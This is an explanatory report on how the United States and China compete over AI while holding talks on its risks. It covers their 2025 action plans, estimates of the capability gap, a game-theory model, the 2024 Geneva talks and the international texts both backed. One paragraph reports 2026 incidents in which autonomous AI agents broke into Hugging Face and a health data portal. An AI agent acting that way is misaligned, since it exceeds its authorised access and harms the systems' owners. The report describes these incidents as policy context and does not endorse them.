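# How the United States and China cooperate on AI governance while competing over AI

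## What the two governments compete over and what they talk about

The United States and China have the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government regards leadership in AI as a source of economic and military strength. The two governments also have to deal with each other over the risks of these systems. Since 2023 their officials have held talks on those risks, both governments have backed some of the same international texts, and their leaders have declared that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. In September 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

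On 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Bessent used the term "SI", short for super intelligence, which has been the Trump administration's name for AI since September 2026. The administration's documents do not use the term to mean AI beyond human ability.

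### What each government says it wants

The fullest American statement of aims is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 with "Winning the Race" on its cover. In the opening statement, Trump calls holding "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Marco Rubio, then Secretary of State and acting national security adviser, called winning the race "non-negotiable" in the accompanying White House release.

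Most of the plan concerns domestic policy, calling for less regulation and more data centres, chip factories and electricity. It addresses China under diplomacy and security, where the White House wants to export American AI to allies, enforce its controls on computing hardware more strictly, and counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The stated goal is to build an alliance on American technology and keep adversaries from "free-riding" on it. The Commerce Department is to set up programmes that bundle hardware, models, software and applications into export packages, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

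China's government published its own plan a few days later, and Premier Li Qiang announced it at the World AI Conference. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) traces the plan to an initiative that Xi launched in October 2023. The language is very different from that of the American plan. The thirteen-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted in full on 26 July, calls AI "an international public good". It says that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, that rules should respect national sovereignty, and that richer countries should help the Global South get computing power, data and training.

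The Chinese text serves its government's interests too. China gives up little by calling to "reduce and remove technology barriers", because its companies face American restrictions on advanced chips, and a UN process gives weight to the many developing countries whose support China seeks. The thirteen points include no deadlines or budgets, and there are no duties for China in particular. A newer plan of 17 July 2026 covers eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

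The two plans, both written before the 2026 summits, include much of the same safety work. Under its domestic headings, the White House plan lists research on making AI systems interpretable and controllable, a system of evaluations, and a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents. The Chinese plan includes risk assessment, a testing system, emergency response and research on interpretability. The plans differ on whom to share this work with. China's plan proposes sharing information on safety risks and creating platforms on which countries recognise each other's safety assessments. The American plan's international headings cover allies, controls and competition, and none of them proposes talks with Beijing.

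### Who speaks for each side

Several bodies with different roles speak for each government. The White House sets the US position and runs the summits. The Treasury has a large part because Bessent handles much of the economic relationship with China, and he explained the purpose of the new dialogue in November. The State Department conducts diplomacy, including negotiations over international texts. The Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, so it has the technical staff for talks with China about safety testing, but it also licenses exports of advanced chips and withholds hardware from China.

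China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes the government's positions and accounts of meetings. The Ministry of Commerce handles trade talks and China's own export controls. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online services, including chatbots and other generative AI offered to the public, so it is an obvious participant in any arrangement that requires Chinese companies to report something. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, issued the 2026 plan together with other departments.

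### How close the two countries are

The size of the American lead partly determines how much either government thinks it can safely slow down. Several organisations have tried to measure that lead in months, and their estimates depend on which models and tests they use.

In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. Epoch combines scores on many benchmarks into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in as few as 5% of resampled sets of scores. When Epoch required the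 open model's estimated score to be higher than the older leader's, the average lag grew to six months. Epoch warns that both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and leading laboratories do not always release their best models.

This comparison is between open and closed models, so it only roughly measures the gap between China and the United States. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, but Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus is Chinese and closed. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly in an earlier analysis. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. No Chinese model had then passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. In Epoch's May 2026 data, however, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company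 Moonshot, scores 151.6 to o3's 147.3.

The US government's figure is larger. On 1 May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own published results implied about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the Chinese model scored 97% against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but it scored 44% against 78% on an unpublished programming test that CAISI built. Unpublished tests are harder to train for, and CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, both of which support its estimate. But outsiders cannot rerun the unpublished tests, and CAISI is not a neutral party. Its parent agency, NIST, states that Trump's action plan gave CAISI the task of evaluating Chinese models.

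In July the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a narrower measurement, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute gave them 70 separate hacking tasks and simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the separate tasks as the best closed models released four months before it, and it matched a model almost seven months older on the long attacks. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that the institute measured through most of 2025. The institute cautions that the result covers only cyber skills, that the simulated networks had no active defenders, and that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that two closed American models made in April 2026.

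That last caution seems justified. In a joint test, the British and American institutes found Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 well behind the leading models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In October, a further estimate, summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, put the top open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

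The 2026 evidence thus suggests that the United States leads China by roughly four to eight months, counting only released models. Chinese companies stay this close with far less hardware. In 2025 the American company Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In remarks reported by the US-funded broadcaster VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

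### Why rivals hurry, and why they talk

Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. A state takes a step to make itself safer, its rival cannot tell whether the step is defensive and responds in kind, and both end up less safe. With AI, the step might be a new data centre, a military application or a shorter period of testing before release.

An example with invented numbers shows how two states that both prefer caution may still hurry. The table gives the value to state A of each combination of choices, and the values for state B are the same with the roles reversed.

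| | B is cautious | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 4 | 0 |
| A hurries | 3 | 2 |

Both states like mutual caution best, but A has to choose without knowing what B will do. If A thinks B will be cautious with probability p, A's expected payoff is 4p from caution and 3p + 2(1 − p) from hurrying, so caution is better only when p is above two thirds. On these numbers, a government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to be cautious should still hurry. Both sides can end up hurrying without being reckless, because falling behind alone is much worse than hurrying together.

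In this situation reassurance is useful, since anything that credibly raises p can tip both sides towards caution. It stops being useful if a government values the lead for its own sake. Change the 3 in the table to a 5, so that A gains most by hurrying while B holds back, and hurrying is the better choice whatever A believes about B. Much of the disagreement about US–China cooperation comes down to which of these tables is closer to the truth. "Unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance sounds like the version with the 5. Bessent's stated wish to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" makes more sense in the version with the 3. (The model also leaves out that private companies set much of the pace.)

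The worse both governments believe a shared accident would be, the less trust they need to choose caution. Suppose that hurrying makes an accident more likely and that the accident hurts both countries, so that each loses one point whenever at least one of them hurries. In the original table, A then needs to be only 50% confident that B will be cautious, instead of 67%. With the 5, a shared loss of two points makes caution worth choosing again, provided that A is at least two-thirds confident.

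The two governments have a second reason to talk, which applies even if neither will slow down. VOA mentions two incidents from 2026. In one, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. In the other, Australia's government said that an OpenAI agent had breached a health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to work out quickly whether the breach was a malfunction or an attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, makes the same distinction between accidents and deliberate attacks. A warning from the other government could help officials tell which had happened, if they believed it.

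### Talking, declaring and changing behaviour

Such a warning line would be a confidence-building measure, a step like a hotline or advance notification that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons or technology. McGuire uses the term for dialogue itself. Diplomats number the types of dialogue by how official they are. Track 1 is talks between governments, Track 1.5 brings together outside experts and officials attending in a private capacity, and Track 2 involves only private experts. After an official meeting, each government usually publishes its own account, called a readout. The two readouts may differ, and a point that appears in only one of them is weak evidence that the other side agreed to it. Governments' commitments on AI are mostly non-binding, meaning they are public promises that create no legal duty and carry no penalty if broken.

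News reports and officials use the word "cooperation" for three things that should be distinguished. The governments may talk. They may declare the same principle, in a joint statement or by backing the same text. Or one or both may change what they do, or refrain from doing something, because of their exchanges. Evidence of talks is easy to find because meetings have dates and participants. A shared declaration requires a check of the wording, since two governments can endorse a phrase and mean different things by it. A change in behaviour is the hardest to establish, because outsiders often cannot see what a military or a laboratory does, and a government may do what it promised for reasons of its own.

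Talks can be worth holding even if no declaration follows. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the realistic short-term goal was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. But an agreement to set up an incident channel may not by itself change what either government does. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, pointed out that before either government could warn the other of a serious incident, it would need a domestic system that obliges its own AI companies to report one. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to require a warning.

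## The Geneva talks of May 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The talks followed from a meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California, near San Francisco, where an Asia-Pacific summit was under way.

### The pledge that the presidents did not make

Four days before Biden and Xi met, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that they were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. The exclusive, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, cited two unnamed sources for the pledge, which went far beyond an agreement to hold talks.

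Other journalists had heard something different. Bishop (2023), in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, wrote that a pledge would shock him. He expected a working group, which Beijing also wanted so that it could complain about American technology controls. Semafor made a similar prediction in *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks on AI* (2023). Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told the outlet that neither military was likely to give up autonomous drones it had used for years, though he thought an agreement on nuclear systems was more plausible.

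There was reason for doubt even on nuclear systems. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) reports that Washington had just dropped a passage from its own declaration on military AI that promised, along with Britain and France, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's ambassador for arms control, said the United States removed it so that it would not keep other countries from signing. China had not endorsed the declaration.

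The presidents announced that their governments would hold talks on AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) covers AI in one sentence, in which the leaders affirm the need to address the risks of advanced systems "through U.S.-China government talks". Biden told reporters that experts from both countries would discuss "risk and safety issues". Neither he nor the White House connected AI with nuclear weapons. The newspaper's exclusive was therefore wrong about Woodside, though the part about nuclear weapons anticipated a statement that the two presidents made in Lima a year later.

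In *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan 2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, called the result "a modest deliverable" and noted that neither government had said what form the talks would take. The Chinese statement was vaguer than the American one and listed AI with counter-narcotics and other subjects on which the two governments should cooperate through new or existing channels. Sheehan also asked whom the Americans would be talking to. The Cyberspace Administration of China wrote the domestic rules on AI, but the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the delegation to Britain's AI Safety Summit two weeks before the Biden-Xi meeting. Beijing eventually sent officials from both agencies to Geneva, under a delegation head from neither.

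### What each side said it wanted

The talks took six months to arrange. According to Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024), American officials told reporters on 10 May 2024 that the delegations would exchange initial thoughts on technical risks, with an emphasis on advanced systems. The officials planned no joint statement, other "deliverables" or technical collaboration, and they would not negotiate over "technology protection policies", which include the export controls on advanced chips.

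In Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024), a senior official compared the talks to Cold War contacts with the Soviet Union. He said that their results would influence later rounds and that the Americans would raise concerns about the Chinese military's growing use of AI. He declined to comment on whether the two sides might pledge to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions.

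The Chinese agenda was wider. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item allowed China to raise the export controls, which Washington had just said were not up for negotiation. So the two governments disagreed about the subject of the meeting before it began.

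In April, The Diplomat (2024) had published a proposal for avoiding this sort of collision. The two sides would discuss only civilian matters, above all standards and procedures for testing models, on the theory that they would negotiate more candidly without security on the agenda. Judging by the officials it chose to lead its delegation, Washington intended to discuss security.

### Who went to Geneva

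About nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology and national security on the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Both held technology posts, while their Chinese counterpart, Yang Tao, ran the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs.

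Singer (2026) argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the talks disappointed mainly because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* makes a related argument that Beijing saw the talks as concerning relations with the United States first and AI second, and that party leaders would not hand so sensitive a subject to engineers or company executives. American officials wanted to treat the risks of AI as a separate problem, but their Chinese counterparts resisted.

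The contrast is real but easy to overstate. Yang's delegation included the Cyberspace Administration, the science and industry ministries, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Several of those bodies regulate or promote AI. The American delegation included the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls. It is also unsurprising for a foreign ministry to put its North America department in charge of a dialogue with the United States. The choice of leader is reasonable evidence of Beijing's main priority, but it does not show that the Chinese side lacked people who could discuss AI.

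### Two accounts of one meeting

The governments published separate readouts the next day. The White House issued the American readout as *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Yang's department posted the Chinese readout on WeChat, and the newsletter Geopolitechs translated it in full. The quotations in the right-hand column below come from that translation.

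| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the talks | Each side's approach to AI safety and managing risk | Risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of mutual concern" |
| Specific risk named | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | None |
| What AI should be | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "beneficial, safe, and fair" |
| Who should set the rules | A "global consensus", with no institution named | A broadly accepted framework, with the UN in the leading role |
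| Complaint | China's misuse of AI | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| What comes next | Open lines of communication | Continued work on what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

The talks were about AI risk, but neither government's readout mentioned cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems or nuclear weapons. The only danger either government singled out was "misuse", which the Americans did not explain. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, noted that Watson gave no details of what kind of misuse she meant or who else was responsible for it. The Americans most likely meant military AI, since an official had promised before the talks to raise it. Other possibilities are election interference, which officials had told Axios might come up, and China's use of AI in surveillance, which Keaten and Chan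 describe.

The Chinese complaint more clearly refers to American restrictions, the most important of which were the chip controls. English versions of the complaint differ in how angry they sound. Geopolitechs has a "stern stance" on "restrictions and pressure", while *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, has a "solemn position" on "restrictions and repression".

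The two readouts overlap little. According to the Chinese readout, both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities as well as risks. The American readout describes an exchange of perspectives, and the only shared view it reports is the one from Woodside, that government experts should meet.

Four people who attended the talks later described a worse meeting than the readouts suggest. They told the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally" see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. Project Syndicate's essay reports a similar suspicion among Chinese experts on AI governance, many of whom saw the American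 approach as an attempt to lock China into second place. They considered the risks distant, while the export controls were already hurting Chinese companies.

Accounts differ on whether Beijing really thought the risks remote. Sullivan believes it did, because Chinese companies were concentrating on applying AI in industry and were less preoccupied than American ones with building AI that matches humans at every intellectual task. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Beijing was as uninterested as it claimed. He notes that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that heads of leading laboratories complain of a shortage of computing power at the frontier. But his examples date from 2026 and concern engineers and executives, so they are little evidence of what the officials in Yang's delegation believed in 2024.

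The two sides seem to have been more receptive to discussing the risk of AI causing a nuclear war. A little over a week after the talks, The Japan Times reported that officials from both sides had stressed a shared desire to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer. But on 24 June, when asked about the talks at a conference, Chhabra disclosed that China did not accept the American policy restricting the use of AI in connection with nuclear weapons, according to The Washington Times (2024).

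### The second round

Neither readout set a date for another meeting. The subject came up again when Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, ends with a list of agreed arrangements, including a video call between military commanders and a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time".

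The American account, the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's meeting* (2024), mentions the call between commanders but not the second round of AI talks. On AI, it states only that the two men discussed "progress and next steps" on the Woodside commitments, which included AI safety. It is unclear why the Americans left out the second round. They may not have wanted to spend another day on export controls, or they may have seen no point in announcing a meeting without a date.

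Biden had less than five months left in office. When he met Xi in Lima in November, the White House said the two leaders "took stock" of work since their Woodside summit on several subjects, including the risks of AI.

The second round almost certainly never took place. Both governments announced the Geneva meeting in advance and described it afterwards. They would probably have done the same for a second one, but no such record has come to light. Later accounts are consistent with this. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) goes straight from Geneva to Lima in its summary of events, and a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review described "a two-year halt in official AI safety engagement". Neither states outright that no second round happened, so the conclusion is inferred from the lack of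 any record of one.

Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to "pick up that dialogue" and found little interest. His account warrants some caution because he served the other party, but it is consistent with the July 2025 action plan, which does not include such talks among its international aims.

### Did Geneva fail?

China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the talks ended without decisions, deliverables or a joint statement, as everyone had expected. American officials had ruled out a statement four days before the talks. The lack of a text does not show that the talks failed, because neither side had set out to produce one.

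The Los Angeles Times describes an American delegation that came with high hopes, whereas officials at the 10 May briefing set low expectations. Both accounts can be true, because officials who want a serious discussion have good reason to lower expectations of a public result. If so, the Americans were hoping for a good conversation, and the talks seem to have disappointed them. They wanted to discuss the technical risks of advanced systems but, according to attendees, mostly did not get to.

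This is a better argument for failure than the missing text, and it is roughly the one Singer makes. But it relies on four anonymous attendees who spoke two years later and described American hopes, and no comparable account exists from the Chinese side. China may have been reasonably satisfied with the day. Semafor quoted a China specialist at Carnegie who thought Beijing's aim was to be seen as "a responsible power", and a seat at the first official talks served that aim whatever anyone said there. China also got to protest against the export controls face to face, though it did not get them lifted. Singer mentions a "chips for safety" bargain, in which Washington would relax the controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety, as an idea that made no progress in 2024.

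The lack of a second round matters more than the lack of a statement. Officials had presented Geneva as groundwork for further rounds, so without them the talks did not serve their purpose. The wider US-China relationship may partly explain why no second round followed. A commentary in RSIS (2024), published a week after the talks, warned that a dialogue on AI could not be fully separated from the rest of the relationship.

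### Did Geneva prepare the later statements?

On a more favourable view, the talks made the Lima statement possible. Sandia's summary leans towards this view, calling the talks' outcomes "modest" and then naming Lima as the most significant advance. The order of events is at least consistent with it. Officials discussed the danger of computer-triggered nuclear war in May, Chhabra reported a Chinese refusal in June, Sullivan and Wang kept AI on their agenda in August, and the presidents made their statement in November. The Americans may have learned in Geneva that nuclear control was the one subject on which Beijing might change its position, though it had not yet done so.

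The idea of limiting AI's role in the command and control of nuclear weapons predated the Geneva talks. Before the Woodside summit, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Breaking Defense that the White House wanted to engage China on it. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, called it "the lowest-hanging fruit" in the same report. On the day of the Geneva talks, observers told the South China Morning Post (2024) that both governments would favour requiring human input in decisions about nuclear warheads. Since observers already expected such an agreement, the two governments might have reached it in Lima without the Geneva talks.

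Beijing's position changed after June, when the Geneva talks were already over. The known high-level contact on AI between then and Lima was Sullivan's meeting with Wang, so the breakthrough is more likely to have come through their channel than through Yang's and Chhabra's. Sullivan described Lima as "a breaking of the seal", which suggests he did not think Geneva had already broken it. An account from the negotiators of how they arrived at the Lima wording would settle the matter, but none has appeared. The claim that Geneva prepared the way for Lima is plausible, but it rests almost entirely on the sequence of dates.

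The evidence linking the Geneva talks to those agreed in 2026 is even weaker. In May 2026, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI. The Los Angeles Times attributes the renewed interest to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities. Singer also points to a change in China, where the Shanghai AI Lab had begun running its own tests for extreme risks, a subject the Chinese delegation had dismissed in Geneva.

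## Which international texts on AI both countries have backed

The Geneva talks produced no joint text, but the two governments have backed each other's proposals at the United Nations (UN). In March 2024, eight weeks before Geneva, China co-sponsored an American resolution on AI in the General Assembly. On 1 July, seven weeks after Geneva, the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution with American support. The two governments have also signed some of the same summit declarations, though each has turned down texts that the other accepted.

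The table lists the main texts, none of which creates a legal duty for a state. A General Assembly resolution is a recommendation to governments, although the Assembly can also use one to organise the UN's own work, for example by setting up a panel.

| Date | Text | Led by | Legal force | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to Action on military AI, The Hague | Netherlands, South Korea | Non-binding | Endorsed | Endorsed |
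| February 2023, revised November 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI | United States | Non-binding | Led | Did not endorse |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | United Kingdom | Non-binding | Signed | Signed |
| 21 March 2024 | UN resolution 78/265 on trustworthy AI | United States | Non-binding | Led | Co-sponsored |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement on AI safety | South Korea, United Kingdom | Non-binding | Signed | Did not sign |
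| 1 July 2024 | UN resolution 78/311 on capacity-building | China | Non-binding | Supported | Led |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action on military AI, Seoul | South Korea, Netherlands | Non-binding | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| December 2024 | UN resolution 79/239 on military AI | Netherlands, South Korea | Non-binding | Voted for | Voted for |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | France, India | Non-binding | Did not sign | Signed |
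| 26 August 2025 | UN resolution 79/325, creating a scientific panel on AI | Spain, Costa Rica | Sets up a UN body, no duties for states | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| February 2026 | Military AI summit declaration, A Coruña | Spain | Non-binding | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's members | UN Secretary-General | Fills the UN body, no duties for states | Voted against | Voted for |
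| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | India | Non-binding | Signed | Signed |

Both governments backed seven of these thirteen texts. The United States backed all eight that were put forward under President Biden, while China refused three of them. Of the five put forward since Trump returned to office in January 2025, China has backed four and the United States two. So the American record changes with the president, while China's depends more on a text's subject and who wrote it. Three of the four texts that China refused concern military AI, and the United States or its allies led all four.

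### The two UN resolutions of 2024

In December 2023, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador to the UN, began seeking China's support for a resolution on AI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). American diplomats took comments from 120 countries. Developing countries asked for language on threats to jobs and on the electricity and broadband people need before they can use AI. China was not among the 55 sponsors listed on the 11 March draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The final resolution had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

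China soon prepared its own resolution. In May, The Business Standard's *China prepares UN resolution to tap AI for good* quoted a spokeswoman for the Chinese mission as saying that the rapid development of AI had not fully benefited most developing countries. The proposal became resolution 78/311, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The draft listed 28 sponsors when China tabled it, and the United States was not among them. Only four countries, Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia, were on the initial sponsor lists of both resolutions. More than 140 countries eventually sponsored the Chinese one.

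It is well documented that China co-sponsored the American resolution. Commentators often say the United States co-sponsored the Chinese one in turn, but this is less certain, because ABC News reports American "support" without calling the United States a co-sponsor. The UN General Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, so there is no roll call to check. The United States did not block the Chinese text, and Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, publicly thanked it for a "positive role" in the process.

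#### What each resolution asks for

The American resolution covers only AI "in the non-military domain". It presents AI as a way to reach the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims for 2030 that include ending poverty. The UN General Assembly encourages governments to promote the testing of AI systems before deployment. It also encourages ways for users and outsiders to report vulnerabilities, misuse and "artificial intelligence incidents", and it favours human oversight of automated decisions and watermarks or labels on AI-generated content. In the strongest passage, the Assembly calls on all states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law.

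Most of the requests let governments decide how far to comply. The Assembly asks states to act "where appropriate", in line with their national priorities, and while keeping "their distinct national regulatory and governance approaches". On human rights, it gave no outside body the power to decide which systems break the law, so in practice each government judges its own systems.

The Chinese resolution deals with capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries acquire skills, equipment and institutions. The UN General Assembly encourages richer states to provide more training, technical assistance, joint laboratories and technology transfer. It also wants more money for poorer countries and training data in more languages. It asks the Secretary-General to report on the challenges those countries face, one of the few requests in the resolution that can be checked. The resolution has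 little on safety: the Assembly recognises that "improper or malicious" uses of AI could pose risks, but does not repeat the American resolution's proposals on testing, incident reporting and labelling.

#### What the negotiators narrowed

Negotiators appear to have narrowed several of China's stated aims for its resolution. Fu told reporters that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI. In the final text, the Assembly supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN only in international development cooperation, where the UN already has that role. On AI, it recognises that the UN has "an important role to play" in capacity-building. A government that opposes UN regulation of AI can accept both statements.

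The passage most useful to Beijing calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". On the day of adoption, Fu used it to argue against a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier. The rule would restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. But the Assembly addressed the passage to "the international community" and applied it to "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, so an American official could reply that it does not protect technology that threatens national security.

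Another passage notes with concern that actions inconsistent with international law could hinder the development of AI. China can read this as criticism of American sanctions and export controls, which it considers unlawful. The United States considers them lawful, so on its reading the passage does not apply to them.

Both resolutions call for technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". When Thomas-Greenfield introduced the American resolution at the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024), she said the United States understood this to mean voluntary transfer. Under that reading, a company can decline to share its technology and a government can forbid the sale of a chip without contradicting either resolution.

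China made concessions too. The Chinese resolution uses the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" instead of the wording China had used in Geneva. It also adopts most of the American definition of that phrase, but leaves out "privacy preserving" as a feature of trustworthy systems.

#### Why each rival could afford the other's text

The American government could support the Chinese resolution because the text did not require it to change anything. It could keep its export controls and investment rule and decide for itself how much aid to give. Opposing the resolution would have meant voting against help for poor countries a few months after asking them for support. Nate Evans, a spokesman for the US mission, presented the Chinese text as a continuation of the American one, saying that negotiators had shaped it to advance the approach Washington set out in March.

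The human rights language in the American resolution was the obvious difficulty for China, but much of it was familiar from earlier UN texts, and the references to national priorities meant that China would not have to change its own rules. The resolution also made many promises to developing countries, whose support China wanted. Co-sponsoring it gave China a good argument for American help with its own resolution. China also preferred the UN as the forum for AI governance, and an American initiative there strengthened the case for using it.

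Both resolutions left out military AI, on which the two governments would have found it much harder to agree. Fu said the two texts were complementary, with the American one "more general" and the Chinese one focused on capacity-building, as China Daily also reported. They complement each other partly because each left out what the other side would have rejected.

The texts seem to have had little effect on the two countries' behaviour. China and Zambia followed up resolution 78/311 with a *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*, so it at least led to further diplomacy. But the US Treasury issued its final investment rule in October 2024, less than four months after the Assembly called for a non-discriminatory business environment, and China has not announced that it stopped using any AI system because of the human rights passage.

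### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first AI safety summit took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or loss of control. They agreed to identify shared risks and develop their own policies, accepting that these might differ by country. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of those risks.

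The Bletchley Declaration is the clearest acknowledgement of extreme risk from AI that China and the United States have both signed. Judging by attendees' accounts of the Geneva talks six months later, it was a poor guide to what Chinese officials would discuss in private. Different ministries led the Chinese delegations to the two meetings, which may explain part of the difference.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers issued a more detailed statement, which names the risks of models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. The United States signed it, but China, which took part in the ministerial meeting, did not. China's reasons are unclear, though the timing may have mattered, since the meeting came a week after difficult talks on AI between the two countries in Geneva.

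The positions reversed at the Paris summit in February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office. China and about 60 other signatories backed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry and warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian states. The Paris statement contained no regulations, however, and was less specific about dangers than the Bletchley Declaration, which the Biden administration had signed.

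A year later, in New Delhi, both countries signed again, along with more than 80 others. The declaration endorses wider access to AI and a set of voluntary initiatives. Shortly before its publication, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser and head of the American delegation, told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The administration evidently did not regard signing the declaration as accepting global governance.

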